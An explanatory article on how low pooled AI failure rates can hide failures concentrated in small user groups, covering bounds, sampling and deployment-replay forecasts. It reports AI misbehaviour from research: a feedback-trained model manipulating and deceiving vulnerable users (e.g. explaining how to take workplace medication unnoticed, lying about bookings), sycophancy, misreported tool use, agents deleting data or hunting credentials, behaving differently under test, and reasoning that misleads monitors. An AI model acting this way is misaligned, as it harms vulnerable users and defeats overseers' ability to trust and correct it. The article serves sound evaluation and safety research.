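# How low overall AI failure rates hide failures concentrated in small groups of users

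## What a failure rate is an average of

The failure rate of an AI model is the fraction of its outputs that fail a given test. Developers usually report one rate for all users, which can be very low even when the model fails a small group of them much of the time.

Suppose a chat assistant holds a million conversations in a week and fails in 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. All 1,000 failures occur among the 2,000 conversations held with speakers of one minority language, so the assistant fails in half of their conversations and in nobody else's. A second assistant also fails in 1,000 of a million conversations, but its failures are spread evenly, so the same speakers encounter about two. Both developers can correctly report a failure rate of 0.1%.

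A *failure* here is an output or action that a stated test counts as unacceptable, so it exists only relative to that test: a reply can pass a check for dangerous content and fail a check for accuracy. A *group* is a part of the users or inputs that shares a feature, such as a language or a profession; the literature also calls it a subpopulation, slice or stratum. The group's *share*, written w, is the fraction of all use that comes from it, 0.2% for the speakers above. The *pooled rate*, r, is the failure rate over all use together, and the *per-group rate*, rₖ, is the failure rate within group k. One identity connects them:

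r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σ wₖrₖ

If group k has nₖ of the N conversations and a failure rate of rₖ, it contributes nₖrₖ failures. Adding these up over all groups and dividing by N gives the pooled rate, r. In the invented case, 0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0 = 0.001. The pooled rate is therefore an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the conversations, regardless of how badly the failures hurt anyone.

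The identity requires groups that do not overlap and that together cover all use. Real groups often overlap (a nurse may also speak the minority language), so an analyst who simply adds them up will count some failures twice. Analysts usually fix this by treating the overlap as a separate group.

An overall failure rate also depends on each group's share of the conversations. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of users and inputs that a model receives after release, and the mix in a test set may be quite different. The first assistant's measured failure rate would be 25% if half the test conversations came from the minority-language speakers, and zero if none did.

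A model's failure rate can differ greatly between two mixes of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. On OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, the rate was 1.3%, about 350 times as high. For help with non-violent crime, the rate was higher in ordinary traffic, at 11.4 per 100,000 replies, than on the challenging prompts, where it was zero. A hard test set is a different mix from everyday traffic, so readers cannot infer the everyday rate from its results, or even assume that the everyday rate is lower.

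### Messages, conversations, sessions or users

The identity holds for any unit of counting, as long as the shares and the rates use the same unit. The choice of unit still changes the overall failure rate, because some people use these systems much more than others.

In this example, 99 people each send ten messages. The model fails on ten of the 990 messages, one from each of ten people. Then a hundredth person joins and sends 1,010 messages. The table gives the results if the model fails on 202 of that person's messages and if it fails on none.

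| Measure | 99 light users | With a heavy user, 202 failures | With a heavy user, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that fail | 1.0% | 10.6% | 0.5% |
| Users who meet at least one failure | 10.1% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Average of each user's own failure rate | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

One person can multiply the per-message failure rate by ten, or halve it, while hardly changing either per-user figure. The halving deserves as much attention as the increase, because a heavy user who has no failures can make the model look twice as reliable without improving it for anyone.

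Conversations and sessions lie in between. A session is one stretch of use, and for an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) it may contain hundreds of actions. If an agent fails on one action in 1,000, independently each time, about 18% of its 200-action sessions will contain a failure. If the failures cluster in a few sessions, far fewer sessions will contain one, though the per-action rate is the same.

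Real use is about as lopsided as the invented example. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that the busiest fifth of users of a hospital tool for searching and summarising patient records ran 59% of the tasks. A per-task failure rate for that tool would mostly describe 527 people out of 2,635. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied some 573,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers held with ChatGPT models. About 34% of the conversations asked for fiction, but the figure fell to 7.1% when the researchers counted only one conversation per user. They used internet addresses to estimate which conversations came from the same user, so the second figure is rough, but no plausible error in it would close the gap.

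Heavy and light users also differ in how well the model serves them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024 and found that more active users completed a larger share of their tasks. Counting by conversation would have given the most weight to the people who were doing best, so the study averaged within each user first and then across users. The size of the difference is uncertain because the measure of completion is weak: two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a sample, and the label partly reflected how concrete a request was. But the direction of the difference is a good reason to doubt that a per-message rate describes the typical user.

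The unit of measurement also affects how large a group appears. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in around 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. These figures estimate how common such conversations are and don't measure how the model handled them. A reader who sees only the message figure will think the problem is a seventh of the size that the user figure suggests.

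Some developers now choose the unit deliberately. For a study of people who ask its model Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. The best unit depends on the kind of harm. Counting messages makes sense when each failure does its own damage, as with wrong drug doses, but the number of people who receive a bad reply matters more when one may be enough to cause harm, as with a person in crisis. Because use is so uneven, a developer should at least name the unit, and preferably give the rate both per message and per person.

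### Residual-risk claims

Developers publish these rates largely to support statements about safety. *Residual risk* is an old engineering term. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as "risk remaining after protective measures have been taken". A *residual-risk claim* about an AI model is a statement of how much risk remains after testing and safeguards. For example, a developer might claim that an assistant with its filters switched on gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one conversation in 10,000.

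Law and company policy both call for such claims. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harms on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, commits the company to hold back a model whose residual risk is too high. Under the framework, OpenAI must also record why it judges the residual risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A change in who uses the model is one of those conditions for any claim that rests on a pooled rate.

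Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and a failure rate is the most direct evidence of that probability. A developer can estimate the rate before release and check it afterwards. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company now does this. Engineers take recent conversations, replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model, and count the failures. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which predicted how often the model used the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, was off by a factor of 21.

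This is better evidence about everyday use than a hand-written test, but it is still a weighted average. Williams and colleagues explain that the method samples user messages uniformly, so each person counts in proportion to how many messages they send. For the ChatGPT forecasts, they left out business accounts, access through the programming interface, and every conversation with a file attached. Someone who uses the assistant only to go through uploaded documents is therefore not counted at all. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A group that sends one message in a million could meet a failure every time, and those failures would still be rarer than that. Williams and colleagues say that the estimates hold only for the traffic they sampled.

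### Hidden stratification

The concern that averages can hide failures is older than chat assistants, and in machine learning it got a name from work on medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined systems that read x-rays and had impressive scores. Such systems learn from coarse labels such as "lung cancer", which covers solid and subsolid tumours, central and peripheral ones, that look different on a scan. By *hidden stratification* the researchers meant that the data contained subsets of cases that nobody had recognised, and that a model might do badly on one of them. Testing on new images would not reveal the problem, because those images had the same coarse labels. The researchers added that serious disease tends to be rarer than mild disease, so the small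 subset is often the one that matters most.

The researchers tried three ways of measuring the effect. In *schema completion*, an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses in advance and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up an eighth of the cases (81 of 643) but more than half of the misses (about seven of about twelve). These counts are small, though the researchers found the difference statistically significant. Schema completion protects only against the subsets the expert thought of.

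In *error auditing*, someone reads through a model's mistakes and looks for a pattern. A radiologist who did this for a chest x-ray model noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The researchers measured the model's AUC, which is roughly the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain in the image and 0.77 without one. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose condition is life-threatening, and a hospital could not have seen this from the overall score. However, an audit depends on the auditor noticing the pattern, and a very rare subset may produce too few mistakes for that.

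For *algorithmic measurement*, they had software sort the test images into clusters by the model's own internal features, then compared error rates between clusters. This worked on the chest x-rays, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error one. On a set of bone and joint x-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subsets. Methods for finding unnamed groups have developed a good deal since then.

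Across the experiments, the differences reached 20% on clinically important subsets, but some gaps mattered much less. The bone and joint model did poorly on degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.91 overall. The researchers thought this was unlikely to harm anyone because the finding is rarely urgent or unexpected. A low success rate in one group is a reason to check how much harm the failures cause.

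The image models of 2019 are long out of date, but *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, still lists hidden stratification among the main sources of error. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models and notes that the standard leaderboards rarely break their scores down by group. Identifying the groups is harder for a general assistant than for a medical image model. A radiologist can list most of the ways a hip breaks, but no expert has a full list of the groups among an assistant's users, who can be divided by language, trade, mood, software and any combination of these.

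## How a small group's failures disappear in the average

A developer who cannot list the groups among a model's users can still work out how badly a group of a given size could fare. The calculation needs only the pooled rate and the group's share of use. No term in the weighted average r = Σ wₖrₖ can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total:

wₖrₖ ≤ r, and therefore rₖ ≤ r / wₖ

A group's failure rate is at most the overall failure rate divided by the group's share. It reaches that limit when all the failures occur in that group. In the invented example, all the failures occurred among minority-language speakers, so their failure rate was 0.1% divided by 0.2%, or 50%. The table shows the highest possible failure rate for groups of three sizes.

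| Pooled rate | Group with 10% of use | Group with 1% of use | Group with 0.1% of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A limit of 100% means that all of the group's conversations could fail. This is possible whenever the group's share of conversations is no larger than the pooled rate, because there are then at least as many failures as the group has conversations. Even in the bottom row, the group could have a high failure rate. A service with a million conversations a day and a pooled rate of 0.01% has 100 failures a day. If all of them occurred in a group that has 1,000 conversations a day, that group would have a failure rate of 10%.

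The derivation applies to any group of users, whether they are Portuguese speakers, people who never use punctuation, or people who share a combination of features that no evaluator has thought of. If the pooled failure rate is 0.1%, no group that makes up at least 1% of use can have a failure rate above 10%. The groups can overlap, because the calculation compares one group at a time with everyone else.

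For very small groups, though, the limit is almost useless. At the same pooled rate, a group with 0.1% of use could have a failure every time. This couldn't happen to every small group at once, because one such group would account for all the failures, as would ten that each had failures 10% of the time. But the pooled rate doesn't show which groups these might be.

An evaluator who knows something about the users can often get a tighter limit than r / w. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) look for the worst average result over all subpopulations above a chosen size. The evaluator picks the attributes that may define a subpopulation, such as age, race or prompt length. A second model estimates the failure rate for each combination of attributes, and the evaluator averages these estimates over the worst 1% of cases, or another chosen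 share. Suppose the pooled rate is 0.1%, and the worst 1% of conversations by language and topic fail 2% of the time. Then any group defined by language and topic that makes up at least 1% of conversations has a failure rate of at most 2%, whereas r / w allows 10%. If the attributes are fine enough to pick out individual failures, the limit rises back to r / w.

Li and colleagues show how to choose a group size using a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by age or race alone. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, an evaluator could set the group size at 5% of the data, the share of the smallest racial group in that age range.

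An evaluator can also start with the highest acceptable failure rate and calculate the smallest group for which the guarantee holds, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness. With the simple bound, if the pooled failure rate is 0.01% and the highest acceptable rate is 1%, the guarantee covers any group that makes up at least 1% of use. The tighter bound covers smaller groups, but it requires estimating the failure rate for each combination of attributes, which is hard when failures are rare. The pooled rate is also an estimate, so a developer who publishes either kind of limit should allow for its margin of error.

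### Groups that a sample misses

Evaluators measure the pooled rate on a sample, which may not include any conversations from a small group. If they draw n conversations independently and uniformly at random, each has a 1 − w chance of coming from outside group k, so the chance that the sample misses the group entirely is (1 − w)ⁿ. Each conversation has a wrₖ chance of being a failure from the group, so the chance that the sample contains no such failures is (1 − wrₖ)ⁿ. The table applies both formulas to a group that makes up 0.1% of use and fails 10% of the time.

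| Conversations sampled | Chance of nobody from the group | Chance of no failure from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.005% |

A sample of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly include some from the group, about ten on average, but more than a third of such samples will contain none of its failures. Even if an evaluator finds one, a single bad reply in 10,000 looks like a stray error, and the evaluator can't tell from it that one in ten similar users would have had the same experience.

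The formulas are also too optimistic when a few people supply many of the messages. If 10,000 messages come from 500 randomly chosen users, the evaluator has only 500 chances to include someone from a group that makes up 0.1% of users, and a 61% chance of including no one from it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that typical test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They also found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce bad behaviour. A small test set can easily contain none of those queries.

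### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, uses a very large sample drawn from real use. It is the replay method described earlier, in which a new model answers messages from recent conversations. Williams and colleagues use an automated audit to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before. GPT-5 Thinking grades the replies against a fixed description of each known kind of misbehaviour, and the fraction it flags becomes the forecast. After release, the team repeats the grading on real traffic to check the forecast. The method replays one reply at a time, so it does not show how a conversation would develop with the new model, though simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials.

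The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The team made forecasts for that model in 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were other behaviours, most of them deceptive, such as lying about tool use. The team revised the simulation after the model's release but finalised the forecasts before looking at the results.

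Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that models have trouble distinguishing the replays from ordinary use. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the traditional test material. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and so will any limit for a group that an evaluator derives from it.

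When a category's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and OpenAI's challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). All 13 cases concerned disallowed content. Only four involved GPT-5.4 and the rest came from two earlier releases, although a forum post by Williams and colleagues attributes the percentages to the GPT-5.4 study. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one failed on any prompt. Without extremism, the scores would be 9 and 7 out of 10. Everyday traffic is probably a better guide than challenging prompts, but 13 cases are too few to show how much better.

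Deployment Simulation had a harder time beating a much cruder method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The two methods' forecasts were about equally good overall, and Deployment Simulation scored better in only 11 of the 20 categories. However, it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which a developer most needs to know about.

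The worst forecast, off by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's term for passing off browser arithmetic as a web search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release. Williams and colleagues forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns (model replies) in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but they later observed 35.2.

The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. To check, they ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own release. The model and the traffic were then the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

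Even the observed rate is only 0.035% of turns, and the study gives no breakdown by user. Suppose all of these failures fell within 0.1% of turns, perhaps among people who ask for one kind of calculation. Every 100,000 turns would then include 100 from this group and about 35 failures, so the group's failure rate would be about 35%. Based on the forecast, the group's maximum possible failure rate would have been only 1.7%. Any error in the pooled rate changes the maximum for each group by the same factor.

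The search for new kinds of misbehaviour can also miss a small group's failures. The team assumed that the audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 conversations. A behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003%, or 20 expected cases, to be nearly certain to appear that often. If a new failure affected 2% of replies to a group with 0.1% of turns, its rate across all turns would be 0.002%, and the audit could miss it.

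OpenAI has since extended the method to coding agents, with another model supplying the tools' responses so that the agent cannot damage real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of its predecessor's (0.135%). If all 34 of Astra's flagged runs came from a kind of task that makes up 1% of the total, the failure rate for that kind of task would be 6.3%. Astra was flagged less often than its predecessor overall, but more often for searching out login credentials. OpenAI cautions that internal tasks differ from customers' tasks, so the results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

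OpenAI has also begun to look at where failures occur. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), staff sorted flagged coding runs by the user's situation and the model's harmful action, and the categories covered 86% of the flags. In one recurring pattern, an agent started making changes when the user had only asked a question. Sorting the flags this way helps engineers find the cause of a failure, but calculating a failure rate for each situation would also require counting the runs in that situation that went well.

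### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators cannot replay OpenAI's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations from WildChat could be used instead. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and graded the replies in 19 categories. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, more than a year before GPT-5.1, but the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were still within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent traffic. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also appeared in the WildChat test, at a rate similar to that in real use.

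Forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most related to agents and tools as in the rest. WildChat contains little agent or tool use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who give an agent hours of work are almost absent from such a sample, so a low pooled failure rate on WildChat is poor evidence about them.

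Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. A failure that affects 3% of replies to a group with 0.1% of the conversations could have this overall rate. The calculation depends on the group's share of WildChat, however, and the volunteers who agreed to publish their chats may have kept sensitive matters out of them.

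Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. This might mean that ordinary conversations show how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, which is that common failures, such as invented facts, may largely determine both rankings. In that case, a model could top both rankings and still seriously harm a small group.

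### Users outside the sample

Williams and colleagues sampled only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The ChatGPT forecasts also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, traffic from OpenAI employees, and Codex, the company's coding agent.

The bound r / w does not cover users whom the study excluded, because the pooled rate r and the group's share w are both calculated from the sampled traffic. Excluded users have a share of zero, so even numerous failures among them add nothing to the measured rate. If u is the fraction of all use that the sample leaves out, the true overall rate is (1 − u) times the measured rate plus u times the unknown rate among the excluded users. With a hypothetical u of 20% and a measured rate of 0.01%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.008% to about 20%.

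Most groups will have some messages in the sample and some outside it. Suppose accountants send 1% of all messages but usually attach a spreadsheet, which excludes the message, so they make up only 0.1% of the sample. If the measured failure rate is 0.01%, up to 10% of their messages in the sample could be failures, compared with the 1% limit that their share of all messages would suggest. The measured rate puts no limit on the failure rate for their messages with spreadsheets. People may also choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, in which case the excluded conversations would differ from the rest in ways that matter for safety.

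The sample also excludes future use. When the team tracked the categories week by week, they typically varied more within a single release than from one release to the next. Some of this variation came from updates to the models' standing instructions during a release, so it is unclear how much came from changes in what people asked. The team now thinks it should have replayed only the most recent traffic.

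### Rare failures and sampling by strata

Williams and colleagues write that their method can find only failures that occur in the conversations it replays, and that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is about 90%. For future versions, they propose stratified sampling, which they describe as "skewing the sample to make misalignment more likely", and then correcting for the bias.

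Evaluators can test more of a suspect group than its share of traffic would give them, then correct the overall failure rate with the same weighted average. Suppose they can test 10,000 conversations and suspect a type that makes up 0.1% of traffic. A uniform sample would contain about ten of these. Instead they test 5,000 suspect conversations and 5,000 others, and find 500 failures, all in the suspect group. The raw failure rate is 5%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of traffic gives 0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0%, or 0.01%. The evaluators now have an estimate of the overall rate, as well as a 10% failure rate for the suspect group based on 5,000 tests.

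But someone has to choose the strata first. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that the method often falls short when the strata poorly match where a model makes its errors. Under OpenAI's proposal, evaluators would take extra samples where they expect misbehaviour. If nobody suspects a problem in a group, its conversations will go into the low-risk stratum, and the evaluators will test fewer of them than in a uniform sample of the same size.

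Other methods deal with prompts that produce a harmful reply only once in thousands of attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then reweight the results, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model and put more of the computation into partial replies that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods reduce the computation needed to test the prompts evaluators already have, but neither will reveal a group whose prompts are missing from the test set.

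Williams and colleagues add that even stratified sampling may fail when a new model can do things that old conversations never called for. Last month's traffic contains no conversations that use a new tool, so reweighting it cannot show how often the tool will fail its first users. For such cases OpenAI still relies on tests in which people or programs deliberately try to provoke failures.

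## Failures concentrated on vulnerable users

A random sample can miss a small group of users whom a model treats badly. One possible cause of the bad treatment is training on user feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's replies. Developers get this feedback free, and it tracks customer satisfaction, which matters to them commercially. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. When the scores come from users, the model gets better at producing replies that users approve of, and some users approve of replies that harm them.

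Suppose 2% of users give a thumbs up to every harmful reply but to only 30% of good ones. Everyone else gives a thumbs up to every good reply and to no harmful ones. The table compares three ways of replying.

| Way of replying | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies to everyone | 30% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 100% | 0% | 2% |
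| Harmful replies to the 2%, good replies to the rest | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model scores highest if it tells the two kinds of user apart and treats them differently. Its average approval is only 1.4 points higher than that of a model that treats everyone well, but the difference is 70 points in conversations with the vulnerable 2% of users. Training on those conversations therefore strongly favours harmful replies. The other 98% of conversations don't counteract this if the model can recognise which kind of user it is talking to.

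With these numbers, a harmful reply gets more approval on average once there is a 59% chance that the user is one of the 2%. A clue must be about 70 times as common among the 2% as among everyone else to raise the chance from 2% to 59%. A personal detail could easily be that distinctive, especially if the chatbot keeps notes on users from earlier conversations.

### An experiment with simulated users

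Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training has this effect. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model replied to the simulated users, and a second model rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on both sets with a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings levelled off.

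The experiment had four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total, all written by the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking worked, or steer the user away from booking |
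| Advice on actions | A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded these replies. The model started to misbehave within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called this a "temporary loan" and explained how to do it without being noticed.

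Probably not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward such advice, so the researchers divided the users in that setting into two kinds. They called users *gameable* if a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate replies. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller fractions.

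### How the model told users apart

Each therapy conversation opened with a profile, presented as the chatbot's memory of the user, that listed details such as age, job, history and character traits. Gameable users had traits implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while other users had traits implying that they were independent and could make their own decisions. When the researchers gave the trained model two profiles that differed only in these traits, it encouraged the gameable user's harmful habit but not the other user's.

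The word "gullible" strongly hints at which users are gameable, so the researchers also tried other ways of marking users, this time with half of them gameable. In one version, users differed only in their favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to mistreat the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the gullible profiles. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model less likely to give harmful replies at first, so it takes longer to learn that those replies earn approval.

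In another version, the researchers removed the profile and made the opening messages of the two kinds of user hard to tell apart. The model struggled to distinguish them when it had to reply at once but had no trouble when the conversation lasted two turns. The researchers also gave both kinds of user identical openings, so that only later messages could reveal the difference. The trained model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, and the harm spread to 20% of conversations with other users, who would not have rewarded it. These percentages would probably change if gameable users were rarer, because a model with weak evidence about a user earns more approval by assuming the user is the more common kind.

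The colour experiment shows that testing a list of chosen groups can miss the users a model fails. An evaluator might think to check how a model treats people with addictions, but would have no reason to check people who own red shoes. If the feedback happens to make such a detail predictive, the failures will be concentrated among users who share it.

### Benchmarks and safeguards

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions, and the user may suggest a wrong answer. In another, it gives feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. In the toxicity test, it completes half-finished sentences. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users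 scored no differently from the original model.

The most likely reason is that none of these prompts contained the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. The trained models could misbehave in new settings. One that had learned to give bad advice about risky actions also lied about bookings, which it had never trained on. Testing on therapy conversations would have been more informative, but with 2% of users gameable, a random sample of 100 would still have had a 13% chance of including none of them.

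The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour by adding examples from two public safety datasets to the training data. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, the model encouraged harmful habits nearly as much as before. But its benchmark scores improved, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the extra training had worked.

Filtering the feedback worked somewhat better. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, screened out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model being trained could still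 learn to encourage harm from the borderline ones that remained.

In the booking setting, filtering changed the kind of deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead cast doubt on the user's plans, for example by asking whether the weather was good enough for the trip. This was harder to spot, and the filtering model missed much of it even though it had been told that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them counted as deception.

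Language models could recognise the more blatant failures in therapy talk and political questions when given conversations like those used in training. Outside evaluators usually don't have such conversations, so they have to guess which users to imitate, while the developer can look at the people who gave the feedback.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

In computer security, a *backdoor* in a model is a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour. An attacker usually plants it by adding doctored examples to the training data, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The therapy model similarly encouraged a harmful habit when a certain character trait appeared, but nobody had chosen that trigger or tampered with the data. Training reinforced whatever detail best predicted which users would approve of harmful replies.

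Some defences against backdoors would therefore do little to help. A developer could trace every training example to a legitimate user and still get a model with a trigger. Williams and colleagues also point out that this is close to personalisation, which many developers want. The process that teaches a model to give beginners simpler explanations can also teach it to give dependent users worse advice. They add that a user could unintentionally train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with a similar profile.

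The experiment shows that rewards can make a model's honesty depend on who is asking. It is much weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive anyone. The researchers took a model trained with 10% gameable users and told it to write its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. It was often willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases it gave an openly harmful motive.

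There are good reasons to doubt that this reasoning shows the model's actual motives. The model was trained without the scratchpad. Because its explanations were otherwise vague, the scratchpad instructions included repeated requests for deeper motives, which may have led the model to invent some of them. A language model's written reasoning also doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

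In a follow-up experiment, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) used a similar method to train the same small model to prefer certain choices, then instructed it to do the opposite. As training went on, the model's reasoning increasingly distorted the instructions to justify what it had learned to do. This happened both with harmful requests and with a simple choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. The result makes an ordinary explanation more plausible, since strained justifications can evidently arise from training a model towards one answer, even when there is no one to deceive. These justifications still make oversight harder, because a small monitoring model shown the reasoning sometimes approved answers that it had correctly rejected without it.

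### Feedback from real people

The 2024 experiment used only simulated users. Testing with real users would have meant repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might encourage people's addictions. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and the booking tool always failed. The main model had only 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a small fraction of the number in today's leading models. Williams and colleagues also saw problematic behaviour increase in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion, but they tuned these less carefully.

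On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. The update unintentionally made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

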